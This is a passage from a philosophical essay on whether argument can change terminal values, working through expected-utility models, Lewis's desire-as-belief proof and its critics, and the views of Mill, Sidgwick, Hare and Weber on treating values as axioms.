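So a terminal value can end one series of questions and leave another open. If someone asks the doctor what she wants her patients' recovery for, she may have nothing to add. If they ask why she should go on caring so much about it, she can mention how caring improves her life, and a friend can mention how it is hurting her marriage. Philosophers disagree about whether such considerations are reasons to value the thing itself or only reasons to want to be a person who values it. The friend may convince her that she would be better off caring less, and she may still care just as much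 as before.

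## Terminal values in decision theory

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose under uncertainty. In its standard models, new information changes what people believe, and therefore what they do, but never what they ultimately want. The doctor who goes on caring just as much, whatever her friend convinces her of, would be typical in these models. They are probably one reason terminal values can seem beyond argument.

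### The penicillin case

Yudkowsky set out a very simple model of this kind in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, using the sister who needs penicillin. It has four parts:

- the possible outcomes, which are that she lives or that she dies
- the possible actions, which are that her brother gives her penicillin or that he doesn't
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much he wants it: 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies
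- the probability of each outcome given each action: she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

To find the expected utility of an action, the brother multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. He then chooses the action with the highest total.

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

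So he gives her the penicillin. Suppose instead that a doctor tells him his sister is allergic to it, and he lowers his estimate of her chance of surviving the treatment to 0.2. The expected utility of giving penicillin falls to 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so he withholds it. His preference between the two actions has reversed, but the utilities are still 1 and 0.

The strength of his preference for giving penicillin is the difference between the two totals, which is a product of two factors:

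(chance of living with penicillin − chance without) × (utility of her living − utility of her dying)

Before the doctor spoke, this was 0.6 × 1. Afterwards it was −0.1 × 1. The first factor depends only on his beliefs and the second only on how much he cares whether she lives, so medical news changes only the first. If he didn't care, the second factor would be zero, and no medical news could give him a preference.

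The model has no separate value for penicillin, because it links actions directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear only when someone adds intermediate steps. If being in the car reliably leads to being at the supermarket, a person can plan in stages, first working out how to get into the car. Yudkowsky therefore regarded instrumental value as a planning shortcut that people should drop when it stops working. For example, someone who wants to get into a car to buy chocolate won't rip off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would get them in.

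He also used the model against the claim that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only to be happy herself. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the way of trucks, and the philosopher replies that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. In the model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Everyone chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so we can't infer from the mother's doing so which outcomes she cares about. She can value an outcome in which her son is alive and she is not.

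### Why evidence leaves the utilities alone

Each outcome in the model is supposed to include everything the person cares about. If saving the sister destroys the Earth, for example, Yudkowsky treats "She lives and a black hole swallows the Earth" as a single outcome with its own very low utility. Outcomes don't lead to further outcomes, so they can't turn out to have unexpected consequences.

Suppose the brother learns that many survivors of the illness go deaf. He may then be a little less eager for the outcome he has been calling "she lives", as if its utility had changed. A defender of the model would say that he had described the outcomes too coarsely. If he had distinguished "she lives and can hear" from "she lives and is deaf", and given each its own utility, the news would change only their probabilities. Conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning, also updates only probabilities.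 After learning E, a person's new probability for X is their old probability for X given E, written P(X|E).

Yudkowsky says that instrumental value depends strictly on factual beliefs "given a fixed utility function". Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, likewise assumes that the agent's preferences among complete situations stay constant. Both stipulate that these values are fixed, rather than presenting it as a finding from watching people argue.

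Holding terminal values fixed is a useful stipulation. Without it, anyone who started acting differently might have changed their beliefs, their values or both, and the model would predict very little. But the stipulation can't be evidence that argument never changes terminal values. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that standard decision theory derives both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences. If the preferences change, a theorist can assign the person a new utility function. The drug that made you adore the evil demon would have this effect. The mathematics allows an argument to have it too, though the model would not explain how.

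The freedom to redescribe outcomes also makes the stipulation very hard to refute. Suppose a woman who has always hated taking orders joins an orchestra and finds that she likes following the conductor. One can say that her utilities changed, or that "following someone I respect" was always a separate outcome with a high utility and she had never met anyone who made it probable. The second description is always available, even for someone whose values really have changed. It also assumes that she already had a settled attitude to something she had never considered, and people probably do not have utility functions that complete.

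### Coarser values do change

People rarely argue about complete outcomes. They argue about things like a change of government, which could turn out in many ways. The value of such a thing, A, is the average utility of the complete outcomes in which it happens, weighted by how probable each outcome, w, would be if it did:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A) × U(w)

Learning can change this average without changing any of the utilities in it. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), a British voter thinks it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next election, then hears the party's leader explain its policies and decides that the party isn't so bad. Suppose the voter gives competent government a utility of 10 and chaotic government −10. If the voter at first thinks a Liberal Democrat government has a 0.2 chance of being competent, the value of their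 winning is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. If the speech raises that chance to 0.7, the value rises to 4, even though the voter wants competent government exactly as much as before.

Most things people name as terminal values are at least as coarse as an election result. Freedom from authority, for example, covers both a club whose members willingly share the work and a club where nobody books the room. Trying to run a local meetup may have taught the LessWrong author something about what tends to accompany freedom. The author could then have come to value free arrangements less overall without any change in utilities.

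If freedom makes a separate contribution to the author's utilities, what the author learned would not have changed that contribution. The value of a free club would be the contribution of freedom itself plus the expected contribution of everything that comes with it, and only the second part would have shrunk. But a conditional terminal value, like the value of Korsgaard's coat, doesn't divide so neatly into two parts. If someone values freedom for its own sake only among people who can use it, learning that the members of a club are all small children lowers the value of their freedom. So a terminal value in the standard sense can respond to evidence even in a model with fixed utilities, as long as it is placed on something coarse.

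### Conflict without contradiction

The simplest utility function with two terminal values is U = A + B. Let A be the amount of freedom in an outcome and B the amount of order, for someone who values each of them for itself. Suppose she has to decide whether her club should have a strong leader:

| | Freedom (A) | Order (B) | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Strong leader | 3 | 9 | 12 |

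She prefers the leader. Her two values favor different choices, but she has not contradicted herself, and she doesn't have to give up either of them. The values are terms in a sum, so one can raise an option's total while the other lowers it. If two axioms of a logical system contradict each other, however, every statement follows from them and the system is useless until someone removes one.

New facts can reverse her decision. If she learns that strong leaders produce less order than she thought, so that B is 6 instead of 9, the leader's total falls to 9 and she prefers to have no leader. Two people with the same utility function can therefore disagree strongly about leaders, and each may think the other doesn't care about freedom.

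The LessWrong author's account doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the author said order had come to matter *as well*. That sounds like a change from U = A to U = A + B, which no factual discovery can produce in the model. But the change might be a kind of learning if the author had been unsure all along about what mattered.

### Doubt about values

A person who is unsure what matters can spread her confidence over several utility functions. Suppose the club member thinks that either freedom is all that matters (U₁ = A), or freedom and order both do (U₂ = A + B). Let c be her credence in U₁, meaning how probable she thinks it is that U₁ is right. She can average the two functions:

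No leader: 8c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 2c

Strong leader: 3c + 12(1 − c) = 12 − 9c

If c is 0.8, having no leader scores 8.4 and having a leader scores 4.8. If c falls to 0.2, having a leader scores 10.2 and having no leader scores 9.6. Her preference reverses when c falls below 2/7, without any new information about leaders.

Argument could now change her mind about what matters by changing c. A consideration counts against U₁ if she thinks it more likely under U₂ than under U₁. For example, c could fall from 0.8 to 0.2 if she met four independent considerations, each twice as probable if order matters as if it doesn't. That seems a fairly natural model of someone who changes her mind gradually after much reading and thinking.

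This uncertainty requires something to be right about. A moral realist would say that the club member is unsure about a moral fact. Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can say that the club member is unsure about herself, perhaps about what she would value after more reflection or about what she already values. Yudkowsky thinks that people don't know their own values but can often find out by asking what they would do in various dilemmas, though the method is prone to error. If the club member imagines a perfectly free club in permanent chaos and finds that the chaos bothers her, her reaction is some evidence for U₂.

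Whether ordinary facts could also be evidence depends on how the model connects facts with values. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) represent a possible world as a pair: a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of facts about what is good. They allow any combination, because people don't generally know which moral theory is correct. They then consider people for whom the probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its two members. Purely factual information never changes such a person's beliefs about what is good, so learning about any number of well-run clubs would leave c unchanged.

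Bradley and List need only show that beliefs with this structure are possible. They don't claim that everyone's beliefs must have it, or even that people can always separate facts from values. Many people's beliefs surely lack it. Someone who learns that nearly all the people she considers wise came to value order late in life has learned a fact about those people, and she may reasonably become less confident that freedom is all that matters.

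The numbers also depend on putting both utility functions on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by 100 does not change the preferences it represents, but multiplying only U₂ by 100 would make the leader win by 242.4 to 206.4 even when c is 0.8. Here the amount of freedom appears in both functions, so it can serve as a shared unit. Two moral theories with nothing in common would have no such unit.

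Even in this model, no argument changes the fact that the club member treats an outcome as worth U₁ if U₁ is right and U₂ if U₂ is right. If she could stop caring about freedom as soon as a philosopher convinced her that it was worthless, then her only terminal value would be whatever is really good, and she would value freedom merely as a case of it. But most people who love freedom are probably more like the recruit who still bristled at orders after accepting the case for obedience. The average describes what the club member wants only if her desires change along with her beliefs about what is good.

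### Lewis's result

David Lewis tried to show that desires cannot keep up with such beliefs in the most obvious way. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, he defended the Humean thesis that "we are moved entirely by desire" against opponents who hold that a belief about what is good brings a desire with it. In the simplest exact version of their view, a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. If G is the claim that A is good, and desires are on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

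V(A) = P(G)

If this equation were correct, convincing rational people that something was good would be enough to make them want it. Lewis argued that the equation is inconsistent with decision theory. He later called his 1988 proof needlessly complicated and published a simpler one in 1996, which goes as follows.

1. The equation has to hold both before and after a rational person learns something.
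2. Learning that A is true does not change V(A). V(A) is an average over the outcomes in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning A leaves those probabilities as they were, and the utilities are fixed. Lewis's critics call this assumption invariance.
3. Before the person learns A, V(A) equals P(G). After she learns A, it equals P(G|A). Since it has not changed, P(G) = P(G|A). In other words, A and G have to be independent.
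4. So A and G must stay independent whatever else she learns. They don't.

Suppose A is that the club has appointed a leader. A member who has heard nothing thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it has, and, independently, a 1/2 chance that this would be good. Someone reliable then tells her that at least one of the two claims is true, without saying which. She rules out the case in which both are false and spreads her confidence evenly over the rest:

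| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader appointed, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Leader appointed, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No leader, but one would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No leader, and one would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her belief that a leader would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But the club has a leader in two of the cases, and having one is good in only one of them, so P(G|A) is still 1/2. Step 3 requires G and A to be independent, and they no longer are. The equation implies that she now desires the appointment to degree 2/3, but would desire it to degree 1/2 if she learned that it had happened. Invariance implies that this news should make no difference to her desire.

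She has to give up the equation, invariance or the rule for learning, and Lewis gave up the equation. Hájek and Pettit note that the two probabilities can differ widely, and either can be the larger, so the same problem arises for someone whose desires are only close to her beliefs about goodness, or proportional to them.

Step 2 relies on the stipulation that the utilities of complete outcomes are fixed, so anyone who thinks that learning can change them has no reason to accept the step. Lewis defended the stipulation by arguing that a complete outcome includes the facts about what is good in it, so nobody needs to consult their own opinions to value it. He said that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer terrible pain for ever, that would be good. He valued this case highly, although he was sure that it would never arise because pain is not in fact good. This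 conclusion follows if valuing an outcome just means applying the standard of goodness it includes. But few people's desires work like that. Most would be horrified by the prospect even if pain were good in it, and their horror seems a better guide to what they want.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the equation. As Campbell (2017) explains the proposal in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, a rational person desires A as strongly as she would believe A to be good given that A is true, so that V(A) = P(G|A). In the example, P(G|A) is 1/2 both before and after the member hears that one of the claims is true, and learning A doesn't change it either, so the contradiction disappears. The proposal is also reasonable in itself, because a person deciding whether she wants a leader should consider the situations in which the club has one.

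Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to the claim that all rational people desire things according to how probable those things make a single objective good. He didn't try to refute that view, but said it was not the kind of anti-Humeanism he had been discussing. Campbell thinks Lewis confused the claim that each rational person has some standard by which they measure everything with the claim that all rational people share one standard. The first may be true without the second, just as every chain of reasons may have an end without all of them having the same end.

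Campbell also defends the original equation. He argues that anyone who accepts it must take the probability that A is good to be the probability that something good happens given A, so the table above, which lets A and G vary separately, begs the question. He concedes that Lewis could rely instead on an earlier proof, which purports to show that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. If that proof works, the equation fails, but Campbell replies that it is disputed.

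Hájek and Pettit accept the mathematics but deny that "A is good" must always express the same claim. What a sentence containing "I" or "here" expresses depends on who says it and where. If what "good" expresses similarly depends on the speaker's state of mind, it may change when the club member learns something. Her statement that a leader would be good would then no longer express the claim whose probability rose to 2/3, and the claim it now expresses might have exactly the probability that the equation requires.

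Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If the claim can change each time, one can nearly always find some claim with the right probability, but nothing makes it the claim that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that some serious theories do let what "good" expresses vary in this way. On one of them, a person who calls something good is saying that she approves of it. The usual objection is that two people who disagree about whether a leader is good would then only be describing their own attitudes, and could both be right. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds are alike, and so treat a difference in approval as a sign that someone has gone wrong.

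This may rescue the equation, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes to change desires by argument. If the club member's belief that a leader would be good is a belief that she approves of having one, it matches her attitude because it is about that attitude. To give her that belief, an opponent would normally have to change her attitude first.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance. Lewis used the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which people usually interpret as measuring how welcome a piece of news would be. News that someone already has is neither welcome nor unwelcome. Suppose an outcome with a leader is worth 10 to the member and an outcome without one is worth 0. If she thinks each equally likely, she expects 5, and news of a leader would improve her prospects by 5. If she is already 90 per cent sure of a leader, she expects 9, and the news is worth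 only 1. Once she is certain, it is worth nothing. Learning A therefore changes her desire for A, so step 2 of the proof fails.

Whether this answers Lewis depends on what desire is. If the member's desire is the pleasure she would take in the news, or what she would pay to bring the appointment about, it disappears once she knows there is a leader. But she may still prefer having a leader to having none just as much as before, and that preference is closer to what people usually mean by a value. Her utilities were 10 and 0 throughout. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that the change comes from how the theory sets its scale, and that the ranking of possible worlds can stay the same.

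Bradley and Stefánsson also argue, without appealing to learning, that the simple equation is false. They imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard while sailing. You are almost certain, say 0.95, that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation you desire it to degree 0.95. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, but no belief can have a strength of 1.9. With six friends in the water, the equation implies that your confidence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than one in six. The equation fails because it treats goodness as all-or-nothing, when some good things are better than others.

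Other philosophers have looked to the details of decision theory for ways to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, examined how his argument fares under rival versions of the theory, including causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. Williams argues that the problem returns on several standard formulations. He prefers to question whether a person could learn only that "at least one of these claims is true", with no further effect on her views about what is good. Bradley and List also find this information peculiar, because it is partly about facts and partly about values. They think it unsurprising that information linking the two would change someone's evaluations.

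*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) proposes replacing the equation with one that allows for degrees of goodness. On this proposal, how much a rational person desires A depends on how much goodness she expects if A happens. This expected goodness is the sum of each possible degree of goodness multiplied by its probability given A. Saving both friends can then be twice as desirable as saving one, however sure you are that each rescue would be good. The proposal is consistent with decision theory, and the earlier model of doubt about values is an instance of it. When the club member's credence in U₁ fell to 0.2, the totals of 9.6 and 10.2 were the goodness she expected from each arrangement. Lewis's proof does not refute that model, because her desires depend on how much goodness she expects from each arrangement, not on a single belief that having a leader is good.

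Broome's proposal is about what rational people want. The person who accepts that order matters and still minds every order is therefore not a counterexample, though she may be less than fully rational. Broome thought both Humeans and their opponents should accept the proposal, because they disagree about something else. His Humeans hold that how good a world is must ultimately depend on what people desire, so an argument that order is good would have to start from desires people already have. His anti-Humeans think it could start from somewhere else.

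## What calling a value an axiom adds

If Broome's Humeans are right, arguments about what is good start from people's desires, much as proofs in geometry start from axioms. The LessWrong author used the same comparison to explain the stronger sense of "terminal value". People who call a value an axiom may mean any of these things:

- It is underived: its holder doesn't value it for the sake of anything else.
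- It is certain: its holder can't be mistaken about it.
- It is incapable of support: nobody can give a reason for it.
- It is unrevisable: its holder could not give it up or alter it by thinking about it.
- It is beyond discussion: there is no point in talking about it with people who don't share it.

The definition of a terminal value doesn't quite guarantee even the first of these, since a terminal value such as health can be partly derived.

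Calling a value an axiom is ambiguous because the word has two meanings. Traditionally, an axiom was a truth so evident that it needed no proof. Modern mathematicians use the word for the assumptions a theory starts from, whether or not they are evident. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, implies that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. It is an axiom of his geometry but is false in some others. So someone who calls freedom an axiom may mean that its value is obvious to anyone who thinks about it, or only that their own reasoning about values starts from it.

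An axiom is also a statement, whereas a value is something a person cares about. A value can therefore be terminal even when the belief that goes with it is derived. For example, a man may love knowledge for its own sake, but his belief that knowledge is good for its own sake may rest only on his trust in Aristotle. He might give up the belief if he lost that trust.

### Mill on proof

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that "questions of ultimate ends are not amenable to direct proof." A doctor can prove that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but nobody can prove in the same way that health is good. This is close to Hume's point about the man who exercises. But Mill denied that people must therefore accept or reject ultimate ends by blind impulse or arbitrary choice. He thought "proof" also had a wider sense, in which one can offer considerations that lead the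 intellect to accept or reject a claim about ultimate ends.

Mill's reply to one objection shows what he had in mind. Critics said a life with no higher end than pleasure was fit only for swine. He replied that they were assuming human beings can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. A critic who accepts this reply has one less reason to reject pleasure as the ultimate end, even though Mill has not derived the value of pleasure from anything else.

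Mill also proposed that we can tell which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. He concluded that one is better if nearly all of them prefer it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. The test is open to dispute, because experienced people may share a prejudice. But their preference still bears on which pleasures are better as ends, rather than on what the pleasures lead to.

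In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill pointed out that no first principle can be proved by reasoning, whether it concerns knowledge or conduct. People who disagree about basic facts can appeal to their senses, and he asked whether they could do anything similar for ends. He answered that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "desirable" means worth desiring, and that people desire plenty of things that are not. Even if Moore was right, Mill may have been right that people can support a claim about ends without deriving it from a further end.

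### Sidgwick on certainty

Henry Sidgwick thought ethics had real axioms. Two of his examples in *Methods of Ethics* are that one ought not to prefer a lesser present good to a greater future one, and that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another person. He found these as self-evident as the mathematical axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals. He did not find "I ought to keep my promises" self-evident, however true it might be.

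But Sidgwick did not think that seeming self-evident made a claim certain. Earlier in the *Methods*, Sidgwick set out four conditions that a claim has to meet to be as certain as possible:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims one finds self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgment one has no more reason to doubt than one's own.

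The second condition is necessary because people can easily mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for insight. They often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, even though politeness depends on custom. Sidgwick also warned that when two intuitions conflict, one we took for an ultimate axiom may be "really derivative and subordinate". The LessWrong author's former feeling about freedom could be an example.

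Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, compares an apparent intuition to seeing a line as bent. A claim can seem true as soon as one understands it and still be false, just as a line can look bent when it is straight. Hurka adds that later philosophers with a reputation for dogmatism about intuition, including Moore and Ross, also often insisted that it was fallible.

Hurka also uses Sidgwick's tests against Sidgwick's own axioms. Suppose a man could save both of a stranger's hands by giving up one of his own. Many people would accept the axiom about other people's good if it means only that he ought to do this other things being equal, but few would if it means that he must do it whatever else is at stake. Hurka argues that Sidgwick's axioms are plausible only in the weaker form, but that Sidgwick needed the stronger form to show that the right act is always the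 one with the best consequences. Whether or not he is right, his reasons for rejecting an ethical axiom as Sidgwick used it don't depend on showing that it was derived.

### Justified without being inferred

The philosopher William Alston argued in *Two Types of Foundationalism* (1976) that a belief can be foundational even if something could overturn it. It only has to be a belief that people are justified in holding without inferring it from other beliefs. People may expect a basic judgment to be certain as well, because they think of knowledge as a building, in which nothing is secure unless the foundations are.

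Suppose a woman looks at a wall and believes that it is red, without inferring this from anything. Then a friend tells her that a red lamp is shining on the wall. Her belief was justified but defeasible, so she is no longer justified in holding it, even though she had no premise for her friend to refute.

Robert Audi's moderate intuitionism takes a similar view of basic moral judgments. In *The Good in the Right* (2004), he argues that someone who properly understands a self-evident moral principle is justified in believing it without deriving it from anything. He thinks such a principle need not be obvious, and that a person can mistakenly believe a principle is self-evident. He also thinks people can support a self-evident principle by argument, for example by showing that it follows from a more general one.

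"Gratuitous cruelty is wrong" is as good a candidate as any for this kind of judgment. Most people don't infer it from a theory of ethics, and would sooner doubt the theory than the judgment. But Sidgwick's first condition applies to it too. If "gratuitous" means "without any justification", the judgment is certain mainly because it has so little content. If it means "for no purpose except enjoyment", the judgment has more content, but someone could ask about two adults who both enjoy one hurting the other. Many people would reply that this isn't cruelty. They would then have to explain what cruelty is, and they might discover that they object to hurting people against their will, or to taking pleasure in someone's misery.

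It is hard to imagine an argument that would convince a decent person that cruelty for fun is fine. The reason is that the case against it is overwhelming, not that the judgment is underived. A person can be just as sure of something she has derived, such as that 17 × 3 is 51. Other judgments feel equally basic but are much less secure. For example, someone raised to think that eating with the left hand is obviously wrong may change her mind after learning that other societies have no such rule.

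### What happens to axioms in mathematics

The history of mathematics is a poor advertisement for the idea that axioms are beyond argument. The German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms. One of them, Basic Law V, was about the extension of a concept, which is roughly the collection of things that fall under it. According to this law, two concepts F and G have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both:

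ext(F) = ext(G) ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction in Frege's system, which arises roughly as follows. Let R be the concept that applies to an object exactly when the object is the extension of some concept it doesn't fall under, and let r be the extension of R.

1. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept, F, that r doesn't fall under. But r is also the extension of R, so by Basic Law V exactly the same things fall under F and R. It follows that r doesn't fall under R, which contradicts the supposition.
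2. So r doesn't fall under R. But then r is the extension of a concept it doesn't fall under, namely R itself. That is all it takes to fall under R, so r does fall under R.

Frege had not derived the law from anything, but an argument about its consequences still counted against it. He tried to repair the law and eventually abandoned it.

Consequences can also count in an axiom's favour. In his 1907 lecture *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*, Russell pointed out that 2 + 2 = 4 is much more obvious than the logical principles one might use to prove it. We have reason to believe the principles if they imply this and many other obvious truths, and nothing false. He compared this with how scientists come to accept a general law because of the observations it explains. Similarly, a person might become more confident that all suffering is bad after noticing that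 this would explain why it is wrong to torture prisoners, neglect patients and kick dogs.

Frege had to change something because his axioms implied a contradiction, whereas the club member who valued both freedom and order faced only a conflict. Her position is more like that of mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used this axiom to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Many people find this result absurd, but it is not a contradiction, and most mathematicians have kept the axiom because it is so useful. The club member can likewise keep valuing freedom and put up with its unwelcome consequences.

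Beliefs about value can contradict each other, however. If a man believes that all pleasure is good for its own sake and that a torturer's pleasure in his victim's pain is not good in any way, he has to give up at least one of these beliefs. But fewer moral beliefs contradict each other than one might think. Sidgwick thought that if two moral principles collided, at least one needed qualifying. Hurka replies with Ross's example of a person who has promised to meet a friend and comes across the victims of an accident on the way. "Other things being equal, keep your promises" and "other things being equal, help the injured" are both true, and the person should help the victims while feeling some regret about the friend.

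### Einstein on testing ethical axioms

Albert Einstein's *The Laws of Science and the Laws of Ethics* (1950), which Sam Harris reprinted in *My Friend Einstein?* (2011), compares ethical axioms with scientific ones. Einstein thought that people who ask why they should not lie tacitly rely on ethical premises. Lying destroys trust, people can't cooperate without trust, and without cooperation human life would be impossible or at least hard to bear. The rule against lying therefore rests on the demands to preserve human life and to lessen pain and sorrow as much as possible.

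Einstein wrote that these demands, like all axioms, are logically arbitrary. But he thought they had psychological sources in people's inborn tendency to avoid pain and death and their accumulated emotional reactions to how others behave. He concluded that "Truth is what stands the test of experience" and that people find and test ethical axioms much as they do scientific ones.

Harris takes Einstein to be endorsing a strong conception of moral truth. He may be reading too much into the text, since Einstein also writes there that scientific facts cannot produce ethical directives. Einstein's test for an axiom seems to be whether people will accept it in light of what they have felt. An axiom could pass because it suits human beings, even if creatures with very different feelings would reject it. But an axiom could also fail, which would be impossible if experience could not count against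 axioms.

### Hare on changing a principle

In mathematics, anyone who changes an axiom gets a different theory, but R. M. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, describes how a person can change a basic principle gradually, without abandoning it and starting again. A learner driver is taught always to signal before stopping. One day a child runs out in front of the car, and the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and doesn't signal. From then on, the driver accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a decision of principle because the driver decides what to do in all cases of that kind.

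Hare thought that people learn moral principles in much the same way. They start with provisional rules and modify them when they meet new situations. He also thought that a moral judgment can seem self-evident just because a person has learnt it well, as an experienced driver knows when to change gear without thinking. On this view, people have different moral intuitions because they have learnt to behave differently.

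The driver's rule is a derived value, since its purpose is to avoid accidents, and the emergency shows that following it would defeat that purpose. It is less clear what could prompt someone to modify a principle that has no further purpose. Hare imagines a man who has no principles but can foresee all the effects of each action open to him. If he chooses one set of effects over another because of what they are like, he has begun to form a principle. He had no earlier principle from which to derive the choice, but Hare thinks it would be strange to call it arbitrary, like a coin toss. A person could presumably revise a basic principle in the same way, by seeing clearly what following it would involve and choosing something else.

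A critic could say that the man is only finding out what he already wanted. Hare aimed to find a way to answer moral questions rationally, but his emphasis on decision made some readers think he had left such questions to sheer choice. The memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare* (2004) quotes his account of a dream in which he stood on a mountain top, pleased to have achieved this life's ambition. Then the mist cleared, and he saw around him the graves of all the other philosophers who thought they had done the same.

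### Weber and the limits of discussion

The sociologist Max Weber probably comes closest to the axiom sense. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), he wrote that science can show people how to achieve their ends, what they would have to give up to achieve them, and whether the ends are consistent with each other. It can also help people recognise the "final axioms" from which their ends derive. But it can't settle whether they should keep those axioms, which is a matter for their will and conscience. He wrote that judging whether such values are valid is "a matter of faith".

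Weber's example in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917) is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. An economist might prove to him that his strikes will fail and leave workers worse off by provoking a backlash. Weber thought this would not refute a consistent syndicalist, because his aim is to keep certain attitudes alive in himself and others, which a hopeless strike may do very well.

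Weber thought that people should discuss their ultimate values, even though they might come to understand each other perfectly and still disagree. He observed that people are often wrong about their own values and their opponents'. Discussion can show them what they really disagree about, what their axioms imply, and which of their other values they have overlooked. For example, a syndicalist who believes he is striking for higher wages might learn from an economist that he has another reason for striking, or that he should stop.

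*Max Weber and Positivism*, an essay on the Eric Voegelin website VoegelinView, objects that Weber's own teaching would have been pointless if his students' values were as fixed as he claimed. Weber could reply that he was teaching them about means, trade-offs and consistency. But students who learned all that would probably come to care about different things.

Weber's claim was mainly about what science can prove. The economist Lionel Robbins took a more extreme view in 1932, writing that if people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine". Many critics have blamed such views on non-cognitivism, the denial that value claims report facts. In *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory?*, O'Neill and Uebel (2008) reply that it isn't clear that non-cognitivism puts disputes about values beyond rational argument, and that many recent non-cognitivists have tried to show that it doesn't.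 O'Neill and Uebel disagree with each other about whether non-cognitivism is true.

People who disagree about one end usually share others, which Robbins's remark also fails to allow for. A libertarian and an authoritarian may both love their children, hate pain and want to be fair, and they can argue from these values without deriving them. The encyclopedia article *Moral Principles* describes a harder case, in which people disagree so deeply about principles that they seem to have no common ground. But a value can be underived and still be widely shared. The hatred of pain is as good an example of a terminal value as any, and nearly everyone has it.

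Under Sidgwick's fourth condition, a difference in terminal values is a reason to keep talking rather than to stop. If I find it self-evident that freedom matters more than order, and someone as thoughtful as I am finds the opposite self-evident, at least one of us is wrong. Unless I have reason to think the other person is mistaken, I should become less confident. This applies only to views that people hold to be true, so if one person loves the sea and another the mountains, neither has to suspect a mistake.

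### The missing premise

Someone who wants to conclude that terminal values are immune to argument therefore needs another premise. The simplest version of the argument is this:

1. A person doesn't value freedom for the sake of anything else.
2. Argument can change what people value only by changing their beliefs about how it serves, or otherwise relates to, something else they value.
3. So argument can't change how much this person values freedom.

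The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, a version of the Humean view that concerns what argument can do rather than what "terminal" means. The premise is more plausible for desires than for evaluative beliefs. The man who believed that all pleasure is good can discover that his beliefs contradict each other, whatever he thinks pleasure is for, but this discovery may not stop him from wanting certain pleasures.

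Even for desires, the premise is too strong, because some terminal values are conditional. Evidence that a friend is cruel can end an affection that was never a means to anything. A defender of the argument would have to limit the conclusion to unconditional terminal values, and it isn't obvious that people have many of those.

One could also define "terminal" as "immune to argument". Terminal values would then be immune to argument by definition, but nobody could use the definition to show that a particular value is. Before calling a disagreement about freedom a difference in terminal values, one would have to find out whether any argument could change either person's mind.

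## How to tell whether a value is terminal

It is often hard to tell whether a value is terminal, even in the standard sense, which leaves open whether argument can change the value. People can't directly observe whether one value derives from another, so they have to ask themselves questions and imagine cases. Each of the usual methods for doing this sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Questions and imaginary cases

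The simplest method is to keep asking "why?" until the person has no further answer, but people can run out of answers even when the value isn't terminal. A woman who can't say why she wants to be a judge may want it for itself, but she may also never have thought about it, or not like to admit that she is competing with her brother. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, point out that people sometimes see at once that they value something as a means, and sometimes find out only by probing.

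People may also offer a reason just because someone asked for one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen by quality, and nobody mentioned position. A man who loves gardening for itself may likewise say that it keeps him fit, because that sounds more like a reason than saying he loves it.

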